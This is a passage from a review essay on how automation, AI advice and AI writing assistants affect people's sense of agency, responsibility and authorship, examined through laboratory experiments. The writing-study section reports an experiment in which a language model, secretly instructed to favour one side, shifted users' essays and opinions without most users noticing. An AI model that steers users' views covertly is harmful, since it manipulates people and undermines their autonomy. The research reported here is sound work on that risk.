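Thirty people took part in the experiment with the 33 and 66 percent levels, and another thirty in the one with levels from 80 to 95 percent. Both experiments included full automation. Ratings of control were significantly higher than with no help only at 33 percent. Above that level and up to 90 percent, people felt about as much control as they did with no help, even though at 90 percent the software was removing nine-tenths of every error. Ueda and colleagues summarise the results by saying that automation enhanced the sense of agency until it exceeded 90 percent, which is a stronger claim than their data support. At 95 percent and above, ratings of control fell although participants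 still rated their own performance highly, so success alone did not maintain the sense of agency.

The autopilot and these steering tasks differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Berberian and colleagues' participants could see what the software had decided, whereas Wen's and Ueda's didn't know they were getting help. Concealment can't be the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which help raised the sense of agency even though participants knew about it. What the machine took over seems to matter more. In the steering tasks, people still issued their own commands and the software corrected or discarded the bad ones, while the autopilot supplied the command itself. In the benefits office, a program that fixes a wrong date in the caseworker's letter is like the steering software, and one that proposes "refuse" is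 like the autopilot.

An object's reaction to a keypress can also raise ratings of control without improving performance. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) had participants press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. They told participants that the circle would sometimes stop automatically, whatever they pressed, and it did so in 86 percent of trials. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when participants pressed the key. Participants reported a greater sense of agency over the stopping when the circle flashed. A button that lights up under the caseworker's pointer could presumably have the same effect, although it gives her no more say over the claim.

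### Prompts, imposed choices and effects that come early

In all the experiments so far, the machine helped determine what happened. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, examined a smaller role for the machine, in which it only prompts a person to act. They divided 180 people into three groups. In the "human decision" group, participants pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed. In the "system warning" group, the computer first alerted them to press. In the "system decision" group, the computer triggered the tone and participants only observed. The delay before the tone was between 1250 and 2250 ms. Participants reproduced the delay by pressing the spacebar at its beginning and end, instead of estimating it as a number.

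On average, participants reproduced the delay 29 ms too short when they acted on their own, 31 ms too long after a warning and 84 ms too long when the computer acted. All three differences were significant. Participants in the warning group still pressed the key, could take their time and only had to decide when to press, so the prompt alone lengthened the interval they reproduced. The usual interpretation is that they lost some of the feeling of agency because the action was no longer their own idea.

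Mental workload seems unlikely to explain the shorter estimates in the autopilot experiment. Working out a heading keeps someone busier than reading it off a display, and being busy might change their perception of time. But Zanatto and colleagues also had participants remember either two or eight letters during each trial, and the extra letters made no significant difference when participants acted on their own. The extra letters had an effect only after a warning, when they made the reproduced intervals longer, whereas the busier participants in the autopilot experiment gave shorter estimates.

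Zanatto and colleagues go too far when they recommend that a system inform its user about two seconds before she needs to act. They base this on the warning group, whose reproduced intervals were relatively shorter at long delays between the keypress and the tone. To find the best time for a warning, they would have had to vary the gap between the warning and the keypress.

Maj, Jasko and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time!*, included a condition in which participants acted without choosing. The paper is a registered report, so the journal approved the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected data. Participants selected a category of pictures, such as "Entertainment" or "Animals", and then saw a picture from it. In the spontaneous condition, they chose the category just before seeing the picture. In the planned condition, they had chosen earlier, and the screen reminded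 them of their choice. In the imposed condition, the computer picked a category at random, and they selected it as instructed. The imposed condition resembles the caseworker's position when she clicks to approve the software's answer, except that she is free to disagree.

The first study tested 455 people online, with a week between plan and action. Compared with people who followed their own plan, those who chose spontaneously rated their agency 0.44 points higher on a 7-point scale, and those with imposed choices rated it 1.08 points lower. The second study tested 89 people in a laboratory, and each person experienced all three conditions in one session. Agency ratings were 1.36 points lower for imposed choices than for planned ones. They were 0.25 points higher for spontaneous choices than for planned ones, but this difference was no longer significant.

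Maj and colleagues also asked how free the choice had felt, with items such as "It was my autonomous decision to choose the pictures that I saw". These ratings fell by 0.97 points in the first study and 1.58 in the second when the computer imposed the choice. The ratings come fairly close to measuring the decision-level agency that Kong says researchers have neglected. Statistically, the loss of perceived freedom accounted for about half of the drop in agency ratings in the first study and most of it in the second. The number of options may also matter. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one.

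Participants in the laboratory study also estimated the interval between keypress and picture, for delays from 200 to 800 ms. Their estimates were about 17 ms shorter with imposed choices than with planned ones. Shorter estimates are usually interpreted as a sign of greater felt agency, so by this measure participants felt more agency when a computer had chosen for them, while their ratings showed much less. Maj and colleagues had predicted the opposite and question whether the two measures concern the same thing.

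The conflict with the autopilot experiment is smaller than it appears. Berberian and colleagues compared choosing on the spot with receiving the machine's choice, which corresponds to Maj and colleagues' spontaneous and imposed conditions. Maj and colleagues found no significant difference in interval estimates between those two conditions, but all their delays were under a second, and Berberian and colleagues found no effect at 750 ms either. Ratings fell in both experiments when the machine made the choice, while binding fell only in the autopilot experiment, which included longer delays.

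Designers might be able to restore some of the lost agency by telling people what the machine is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, using messages that announced the system's next step in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. They report that the messages improved participants' performance and acceptance of the system, and argue that the same principle could help supervisors keep a strong sense of control. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* reports a stronger sense of agency, more confidence and better performance when a system gave additional information about its decision. It also links a stronger sense of agency to automation that made the decision less mentally demanding, which is hard to reconcile with the autopilot experiment unless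 the kind of help matters. A stronger feeling of control does not mean, in either case, that the person could change more. An announcement gives her real control only if it comes early enough for her to stop the step and she has the means to do so.

A machine can also act before the person does. *Humans progressively feel agency over events triggered before their actions* (Toma, Mattout and colleagues, 2023, preprint) describes a game in which 109 players had to find a target in a grid and click on it before the computer did. The player's click supposedly set off an animation, but an algorithm tried to start it slightly earlier by predicting when she would click from her previous movements and the start of the current one. It succeeded in 86 percent of trials, by an average of 78 ms. After each trial, the player said whether she or the computer had clicked first, and Toma and colleagues treated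 "I did" as a report of agency.

Players claimed to have clicked first in 74 percent of the trials in which the animation had come before their click. This proportion rose over a session of about 40 minutes, partly because the algorithm became more precise and narrowed the gap between the animation and the click. After correcting for that, Toma and colleagues still found a small increase that varied greatly between players. Players' ratings of how often they had won, given at the end of each block, did not increase after the same correction.

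These players may not have felt more agency. They answered a question about which event came first, and 40 minutes of animations that came too early could have shifted only their perception of the order. They also had some reason to claim the animation as their own, because the algorithm relied on the movement they had begun. If office software started to close a claim while the caseworker's pointer was still moving towards "approve", she might also come to feel that her click had closed it. She would have lost the chance to change her mind in the last fraction of a second, perhaps without noticing.

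### What binding measures

Researchers called the binding effect "intentional" because it seemed to require an intention. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes someone's finger press the button, the press and the beep typically seem further apart than they were. In their review of driving automation, Wen and colleagues say the most important feature of binding is that it disappears when actions are involuntary. But someone whose finger twitches may also be less inclined to see the press as the cause of the beep, so either the lack of intention or the weaker sense of causation could explain the difference.

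Critics hold that temporal binding depends on causation. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* recounts evidence that in adults a causal relationship is both necessary and sufficient for binding, whether or not anyone intended the action. It also describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 11, in which binding was about as strong when a machine started the causal sequence as when the child did. In adults, some experimenters found stronger binding for people's own actions than for actions they watched someone else perform, while others found no difference.

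Legaspi and Toyoizumi build the critics' view into their Bayesian model, in which people who judge that one event caused another perceive the interval between the events as closer to what they expect for causes and effects. The model can also reproduce the lengthened interval after a magnetic pulse, because it assumes that people perceive involuntary movements later than voluntary ones. A difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary actions is therefore not decisive evidence that binding depends on intention.

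A third position is that binding requires an intentional cause, but not one's own intention. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reaches this conclusion, having found binding when participants watched another person's movements. If that is right, binding can't show whether a person experienced an action as her own. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* found binding with an artificial hand, but much weaker binding, if any, in some conditions where another agent acted. It leaves open whether the stronger effects came from how the brain combines signals from different senses, which may have nothing to do with agency.

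The link between binding and the comparator model is also in doubt. If binding came from a match between predicted and actual feedback, it should be stronger when people can predict which effect their action will have. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, separated this kind of prediction from control over when the effect occurs, and found that it did not change the amount of binding.

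Defenders of the measure can accept much of this criticism. Causation may produce some binding and intention may add more, as the adult studies that found stronger binding for people's own actions suggest. Researchers can also compare conditions with the same causal sequence. In the first two levels of the autopilot experiment, the same button press engaged the heading and the same feedback followed, so the presence of a cause can't explain the difference between them. Critics can reply that a participant who followed the software's heading may have seen the software as part of the cause and linked her own press less closely to the outcome. The estimates would then still be evidence of whether she felt she had caused the outcome, but much weaker evidence of whether she felt she had chosen it.

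Noise could explain some of the disagreements between binding and ratings. If half of the variation between people on each measure were random error, the expected correlation between the measures would be only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 even if both reflected the same experience, and a small study could easily miss it. Noise is a poor explanation for Maj and colleagues' results, however, because the same change significantly lowered the ratings and significantly shortened the interval estimates.

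Wen and colleagues' driving review suggests that ratings and binding depend on different processes. Ratings draw on inference, expectation and bias, while binding may reflect how causal relationships influence the perception of time. One weakness of ratings is that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them. Berberian and colleagues' participants almost certainly noticed the differences between the four levels. This problem is less likely in Ueda's and Wen's steering tasks, where participants did not know about the help.

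*My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality study, separates intention from the rest of the causal sequence better than a magnetic pulse does. Participants either press a button to switch on a virtual lightbulb or stay still while the experimenter presses their finger down on it. They then estimate the interval between the press and the light, and rate how far they caused the light to come on. The finger, the button and the bulb are the same in both conditions, but the participant intends the press only in the first. The experimenter intends it in the second, so binding could occur in both conditions if anyone's intention is enough. A motor that pressed the finger at random times would remove the experimenter's intention as well.

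## Laboratory studies of instructing a machine or deciding beside one

Besides supervising software, the caseworker can instruct it to "refuse this claim and write to the driver", and leave the rest to it. She can also make up her own mind while an AI offers an opinion. People had both roles long before computers, as managers giving orders to staff and as committee members voting after hearing their colleagues.

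### Giving orders to a person

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, tested 28 people in pairs. In each pair, a leader pressed a key whenever she liked, and a tone followed after 100 to 600 ms. The follower had to press another key on hearing the tone. One of the two then estimated either the interval between the leader's press and the tone or the interval between the tone and the follower's press. The two swapped roles halfway through.

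People gave shorter estimates for both intervals when they led than when they followed (F(1,27) = 7.65, p = 0.010). Pfister and colleagues take this to mean that leaders felt agency over both their own tone and the follower's press. But they compared leaders only with followers, who had to react to the tone within a second. If hurrying made the intervals seem longer to followers, leaders' estimates would look short by comparison, regardless of the leaders' sense of agency. Estimates from a bystander would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

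*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the follower's press set off a second tone. Neither the leader nor the follower appeared to feel agency over this final outcome.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, asked whether agency passes from the person who receives an order to the person who gives it. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander coerced the agent into giving the victim painful shocks. As measured by intentional binding, agents felt less agency when coerced than when they chose freely. Commanders also felt less agency when they gave orders than when they acted themselves, so the agency that agents lost did not pass to the commanders. Similarly, when a caseworker refuses the driver on her manager's orders, perhaps neither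 of them feels like the one who refused him.

People might lose less of their sense of agency when they give orders to a machine than when they give them to a person. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* describes an experiment in which people ordered either a human or a robot to deliver shocks. It recounts the argument that working with another person reduces the sense of agency because people imagine what that person might do, which they don't do with a machine they believe has no intentions.

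### Giving instructions to a computer

Didion and colleagues adapted Pfister's procedure by making a computer the follower. Thirty-six people took part online, and the researchers analysed data from 35. The participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. In half of the trials, the participant pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated the chosen direction. In the other half, the participant pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. The participant then estimated one of the three intervals between these events, each lasting 200 to 700 ms.

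Participants gave relatively short estimates for the interval from the key press to the beep and relatively long ones for the interval from the voice to the movement. Estimates for the interval from the beep to the voice fell in between. Choosing the direction made no significant difference (p = 0.87).

Didion and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this task. The beep separated the participant's press from the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost in a simple game. The ghost won 10 points by moving one way and lost 10 by moving the other. Participants again either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the spacebar and left the direction to chance. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost's movement. Fifty people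 took part, and the analysis covered 47.

After a correction for interval length, estimates averaged 42 ms below zero for the interval from the key press to the voice (p = 0.006). For the interval from the voice to the ghost's movement, they averaged 31 ms above zero, which was not significant (p = 0.059). Choosing the direction again made no difference to the estimates but a large difference to the ratings. Participants mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction and that they hadn't when they had pressed the spacebar, whether the ghost won or lost points.

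Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. They add that people still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. The ratings support the claim about specific instructions, but the claim about meaning is untested because the researchers asked for ratings only in the game and never compared it with a version with nothing at stake.

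The conclusion about the feeling of agency is also less secure than it looks. People underestimate long intervals more than short ones, so the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of interval length and analysed the residuals, the part of each error that length did not explain. Across all trials, the residuals of such a regression average zero:

Σ (actual error − error predicted from interval length) = 0

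If the residuals for one interval are below zero on average, those for the other must be above zero. The figures of −42 and +31 ms therefore show that estimates were shorter for the computer's response than for the ghost's movement, but they can't show that binding was present in one case and absent in the other. Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern, which is somewhat reassuring. Pfister and colleagues also analysed residuals, but they compared leaders with followers on the same interval, so this problem doesn't affect their main result.

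In addition, one interval began with the participant's own key press and the other with a recorded voice. This alone could explain the difference in results. Testing a group that only heard the voice and watched the ghost would have shown whether giving the instruction added anything.

The ratings are easier to interpret. They broadly matched how much control participants had over the ghost's direction, and pressing the spacebar set the ghost moving without giving them any. A caseworker who tells the software to "refuse this claim" should likewise attribute more of the result to themselves than one who tells it to "deal with this claim". Didion and colleagues suggest that designers add friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility. They did not test this, and their participants already gave sensible answers when asked.

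### Acting together with a computer

In a study by Obhi and Hall, as Pfister and colleagues describe it, two people each rested a finger on one end of a space bar and could press it whenever they liked. When one began to press, the other joined in, and a tone followed. Both showed binding regardless of who started, but only the one who started reported being responsible for the tone. Obhi and Hall proposed that the two had formed a shared "we" identity.

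They also ran a version with a computer as the partner. Didion and colleagues report that the researchers did not find the same implicit agency in this version, but that participants judged they had caused the outcome when told so. What an office tells its caseworkers about their part in a decision could influence their judgements in the same way.

In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) used a task that physically connected the partners. The study had 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor, and used it to push one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 ms, and the student estimated the delay. When two students worked together, the cursor stayed midway between their positions, and each felt a pull towards the other's position. When a student worked with the computer, the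 software picked a button at random and steered the cursor straight to it. The software never gave way, so the arm pulled the student's hand through the press.

At the end, students rated their agency in each condition from −3 to +3. The estimates below come from the 41 students who could tell short delays from long ones.

| | Alone | With the computer | With another student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agency rating | 2.57 | −2.24 | 0.24 |
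| Estimate of a 300 ms delay | 314 ms | 341 ms | 387 ms |
| Estimate of a 500 ms delay | 489 ms | 491 ms | 507 ms |
| Estimate of a 700 ms delay | 682 ms | 632 ms | 661 ms |

Ratings were far lower with the computer than alone, but the estimates, averaged over the three delays, did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.30). With either kind of partner, estimates moved towards the middle of the range, which suggests that students were less certain about the delays. Binding may still have occurred when students acted alone, even though the estimates in the "alone" column are accurate. Before every block except the first, students practised alone and then learned the true delays, which would have corrected any constant error.

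In the human pairs, binding and ratings agreed. Relative to their own estimates when alone, the 22 students who said they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates than the 19 who said they hadn't, a large difference of 0.82 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Movement recordings showed that one student usually led. In the 15 pairs where only one partner reported high agency, that partner led in 12 or 13, depending on how the researchers measured leading. Leaders also showed stronger binding than followers.

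The paper's full title says that binding does not reflect the sense of agency in human–computer pairs. The experiment could not test this properly, because all but two students reported low agency with the computer, leaving no high-agency group for comparison. A computer partner that sometimes gave way might have produced such a group. Woolford and Suzuki describe an earlier experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues that used this kind of machine. Binding was stronger with a human partner than with the machine, even though participants believed the machine was human.

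Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding depends mainly on how well people can predict when an action will happen. Their computer moved smoothly, so students could tell when the button would go down even though they didn't control it. If this is right, software that led the caseworker through an approval at a steady pace could leave binding unchanged even if she said she had decided nothing.

### Moral choices beside an AI

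Little depended on the outcome of these tasks, except in the experiments with shocks. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. If an enemy appeared on the radar and the cadet held fire, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the morally difficult trials 10, 20 or 30 allies were also nearby, with a probability of dying between 0.1 and 0.5. The expected losses from an attack were the number of allies nearby multiplied by this probability. With a probability of 0.3, an attack near 10 allies would kill three of them on average, fewer than the five who would die if the cadet held fire, while an attack near 20 allies would kill six.

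The cadets used a basic display, a display with an added risk scale, or a system that recommended the choice with the lower expected losses. After each block of 45 trials, they rated from −100 to 100 how responsible they felt for their decisions. The average was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendations. Binding did not change significantly with the level of support (p = 0.50).

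At every level, cadets could attack or hold fire, and had to confirm their choice. The lower ratings may therefore reflect a smaller contribution, because the software had worked out the risks, but they don't reflect a loss of control. The cadets' choices also hardly changed, as they chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94 percent of trials with the basic display and 96 percent with the recommendations.

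The same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) compared working without an AI to working with an aggressive or a conservative one. This time, the AIs' input influenced cadets' choices in the morally difficult trials. Implicit agency was higher in those trials than in the easy ones, and explicit responsibility was lower with either AI than without one.

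Implicit agency was higher in difficult trials than in easy ones, while felt responsibility was lower in blocks with an AI than in blocks without one. Because these are different comparisons, a cadet could show both effects without any conflict between his feeling and his judgement. The rise in agency is the less reliable result, because binding was weaker in the difficult trials of the 2023 experiment. Salatino and colleagues also warned that a programming flaw might have distributed the delays unevenly across the types of trial. The fall in felt responsibility appeared in both experiments.

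Advice can also change the same person's answer more than once. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied robot advisers, again with military cadets. Some cadets changed their answers and then heard a recommendation to prioritize protecting civilians. Most of them changed again, often back to their original position. Cadets explained their choices by citing outcomes, duties of protection, trust in their teammate and personal values. A cadet who cites his values may be sincere, but his explanation is weak evidence that the adviser had no influence, as with the reasons people gave in the choice-blindness experiments.

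*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, the study in which participants said that their answers were still their own, tested 165 people on 18 moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. Two more groups heard an "AI" that was really a recorded synthetic voice operated by an assistant. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The scripted answers went against accepted moral norms in 12 of the dilemmas.

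The researchers scored conformity with an index on which lower numbers are supposed to mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The AI that gave reasons had significantly more influence than the AI that gave none (d = 0.80), and its influence did not differ significantly from that of the human majority.

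It is hard to say how far anyone's choices moved. The index measures the average distance from "predicted" answers, which the researchers say they derived from the control group. Taken literally, a low score would mean that people answered much as they would have alone, the opposite of conformity. The researchers probably meant the scripted answers, which they wrote to oppose the control group's. Even so, they compared only the three groups under influence, so their comparison has no baseline for measuring the change.

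Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the human-majority group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent when the AI gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it didn't. The researchers infer that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds, whereas the human majority had mostly changed what people said aloud. This is plausible, but people have little reason to hide disagreement from a machine. Consistent answers show that participants weren't pretending, but their answers would have been just as consistent if the AI had never influenced them.

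Some participants claimed authorship while acknowledging help. One said that the authorship was their own and that the AI had given "something of a hint", and another said it would have been harder to choose without the AI. Someone in the human-majority group described following the group as "still my own decision", so such claims aren't limited to decisions made with AI. The researchers interviewed only some participants and used the remarks as illustrations. It isn't clear whether those who claimed full authorship had changed their answers. A better test would record each person's answer before and after the AI's input, then ask them to rate their authorship.

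### What feelings and judgements can show about responsibility

A cadet estimates the interval of about half a second between confirming a choice and hearing a tone, but his rating covers a whole block of decisions, including who worked out the risks. A recommendation comes before the key press and changes neither the press nor the tone, so it can lower the rating without affecting the estimate. A difficult dilemma might change how closely he listens to the tone, and so change the estimate, without making the decision any more his own.

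The two measures also have different sources of error. Interval estimates depend on how predictable the timing is, and there are doubts about whether binding measures agency at all. Salatino and colleagues note that social desirability can bias ratings of responsibility. A cadet who had an AI beside him, for example, can easily put some of the blame on it.

The tribunal hearing the driver's appeal may want to know how far the caseworker is responsible for the refusal. It would learn more by finding out whether she could have granted the claim, and what she would have decided without the recommendation, than by measuring her binding or asking how responsible she felt. Woolford and Suzuki's students gave similar estimates on average whether they pressed the button themselves or a motor pulled their hand. The cadets' ratings fell while they remained free to choose, so feeling little responsibility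 doesn't show that she had little control. The software may also have changed her answer even if she says that the decision was entirely hers. Her manager, however, has a good reason to ask how responsible she feels, because low ratings across the office would be a sign that caseworkers had come to regard the decisions as the software's.

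## Writing studies: ownership, declared authorship and unnoticed influence

After the caseworker refuses the claim, she still has to write to the driver. Suppose the office's software suggests sentences as she types. Researchers would learn little from ratings and interval estimates about which parts of the letter came from her. But writing software can log every suggestion, every word she accepts and every key she presses, so researchers can see how much of the text she generated and how much she took from the machine. They still have to infer what she was thinking when she paused.

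### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States whether social media is good for society. Participants wrote at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock discussion page. About a third, chosen at random, wrote without help. The rest used an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Whenever they paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey at the cursor. They could accept it word by word, request another or keep typing.

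Hidden instructions told the model to argue that social media is good when one group was writing, and that it is bad when the other group was. In early trials, the model's output had tended to follow the writer's opinion if she argued strongly for it, so the software repeated the instruction just before her latest sentence.

Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. In the group without help, 28 percent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. In the researchers' logistic regression, participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as this group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, because the assistant had more effect on people who finished quickly. But it also affected those who spent four to six minutes on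 their five sentences (d = 0.34).

Participants' own opinions shifted too, though less. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They can't identify who changed their mind, but random assignment allows a valid comparison between groups. The survey was part of the same session, so it is unclear whether the shift lasted.

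Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who shared the model's opinion, 10 percent said that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 34 percent said that it had inspired or changed their argument. Among those who didn't share its opinion, the figures were 30 percent and about 20 percent. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. This is likely, but the percentages alone don't prove it, because about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, and many of those who denied being influenced may have been right. A stronger test would check whether opinions also shifted among the people who denied being influenced.

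### Reactive writing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) returned to these logs to find out how the influence worked. They also interviewed 19 people who had just written about the same question with a similar assistant. The interviewer replayed each session, paused when a suggestion appeared or the participant responded to one, and asked what the participant had been thinking. The researchers identified a sequence of three stages from the interviews.

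They call the first "attention capture". Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often while the writer was working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This participant started typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

The next is "agreement-governed inclusion", in which the writer keeps a suggestion if she agrees with it. Participants didn't set a high standard for agreement. Some accepted sentences that didn't contradict what they had planned to say, or that were better written than their own. Several said that judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. Two came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted sentences without reading them to the end. Others rejected suggestions that didn't sound like them or match their experience.

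In the last stage, "post-hoc personalization", participants shortened the accepted text, replaced "however" with "but", or added examples from their own lives. They usually kept the central point, and one described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Even a rejected suggestion could influence what participants wrote next. One who disliked the assistant's optimism wrote a rebuttal, which was still about the topic the assistant had raised.

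Bhat and colleagues call this sequence reactive writing. It is a form of tracking, but the writer tracks many small proposals within a text she is also writing. Participants' explanations call for some caution. A replay reminds a writer of what was on the screen but doesn't record her thoughts, and the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can explain choices they never made.

The logs provide a partial check. After removing incomplete recordings and outliers, the researchers had 1,291 sessions, 462 of them without an assistant. People with an assistant took an average of about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner than people writing alone (248 or 250 seconds, depending on the assistant's stance, compared with 269). The median writer with an assistant accepted 28 of 112 words and finished about 10 percent sooner than the median writer without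 one.

Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session and disappeared when the writer resumed typing. People also pause when they write alone, so the researchers calculated how long suggestions would have been visible to the group without an assistant, which was 72 seconds. They conclude that writers spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions.

"At least" is too strong. The assistant revealed its suggestions letter by letter and people accepted them word by word, so they spent some of the extra time waiting and pressing keys. The statistics for the comparison of total times also imply about 1,515 participants, but the sample had 1,291 sessions, so the researchers may have used different data for that test. And because typing is only part of writing, accepting a third of the words wouldn't save a third of the time even if people could read suggestions instantly.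 The logs do fit what participants described, since people with an assistant paused for longer and saved little time overall.

### Control over sentences and control over ideas

To find out whether suggestions changed what people wrote about, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction", for instance, accounted for 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of its users' finished text. The words that users had typed themselves on this topic made up 7.5 percent of their text. The researchers then used regressions to estimate how a topic's presence in the suggestions related to its presence in the essays:

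| | Whole essay | Only words the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in a topic's share of the text for each extra percentage point of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Variation in topic shares explained by the suggestions (R²) | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds ratio for writing about a topic after at least one suggestion | 3.97 | 1.65 |

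The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. Suppose 20 percent of people who see no suggestion about loneliness mention it. Their odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.97 would raise the odds to 0.99, a probability of about 50 percent. An odds ratio of 1.65 would raise them to 0.41, or about 29 percent.

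The column for typed words is more interesting because accepting suggestions can't directly account for it. But some of the influence probably ran from the writer to the assistant. The model continued whatever the writer had typed, so a writer who had already started on loneliness was more likely to see suggestions about it. The regressions can't separate the two directions, and Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal".

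Comparing the groups avoids most of this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Since Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, the assistants probably caused these differences. The comparison is slightly weaker than in the original experiment because Bhat and colleagues excluded about 17 percent of the people with an assistant and only 9 percent of those without.

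The writers they interviewed nevertheless felt in control. One said they had not been influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions. Another had drifted from a neutral position but was comfortable with that, since they could have taken any of it back. A third had planned to write mostly about the positives but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

They were right that they could change any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Suppose a writer believes four good things and four bad things about social media, and would mention two of each if she wrote alone. The assistant suggests only the bad ones, and she accepts all four because she agrees with them. She believes every sentence in her essay and could have deleted any of them, but the assistant's suggestions have made it entirely critical. She can reject suggestions she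 disagrees with, but she has to think of the missing good points herself. The caseworker has the same problem when the screen shows only "refuse" and she doesn't think of asking for payslips.

*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers, uses "agency" to mean intentionally initiating and directing an action, and "control" to mean the means of carrying it out. By these definitions, the writers kept control but gave up some agency, because the assistant initiated many of the ideas.

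The effect could be much smaller in everyday writing. The researchers deliberately made the assistant favor one side, and it kept suggesting text for that side even when the writer argued against it. Its suggestions also appeared at the cursor, where they were hard to ignore. A chat window or sidebar would interrupt people less. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and participants often accepted text because it was well written, so a newer model might have more influence. Participants also wrote about only one topic, social media. Many people believe it does both good and harm, so they can agree with almost any suggestion about it. They would probably be harder to influence on a question where they had a firm view. Bhat and colleagues limit their strongest conclusions to opinionated assistants.

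### Who owns the text and who signs it

A writer may put her name to a text that doesn't feel like hers. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, separated psychological ownership from declared authorship by asking 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person made four:

- Writing: the participant wrote the whole postcard.
- Editing: GPT-3 supplied a postcard, and the participant could change up to 30 words.
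- Choosing: the participant picked one of three generated postcards.
- Getting: the participant received one generated postcard and could not change it.

Participants uploaded each postcard to a website with a blank author field, where they could enter anyone or anything. They also answered the question "To whom should this text belong" on a scale from −50 (me) to +50 (AI).

People did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they often did not name the AI as an author either. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. A second experiment, with 96 people, compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter and showed that failing to credit a ghostwriter is not unique to AI. Participants attributed ownership to the human ghostwriter more readily than to the AI, which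 made the gap between ownership and declared authorship wider for the human.

It isn't necessarily dishonest either. The name on a postcard shows who is sending greetings, and few people would expect it to show who wrote the words. The researchers also ran both experiments before the journal *Nature* and others had published policies on crediting AI. The ownership question is also an imperfect measure, because participants had to say who *should* own the text. Someone could think that a postcard should belong to her even though it doesn't feel like hers.

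### What raises and lowers ownership

People tend to feel less ownership of a text when the machine does more of the writing. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes one experiment in which people felt less ownership when an AI was the writer than when it was the editor. In another, suggestions reduced ownership, and paragraph-length suggestions reduced it more than single sentences did.

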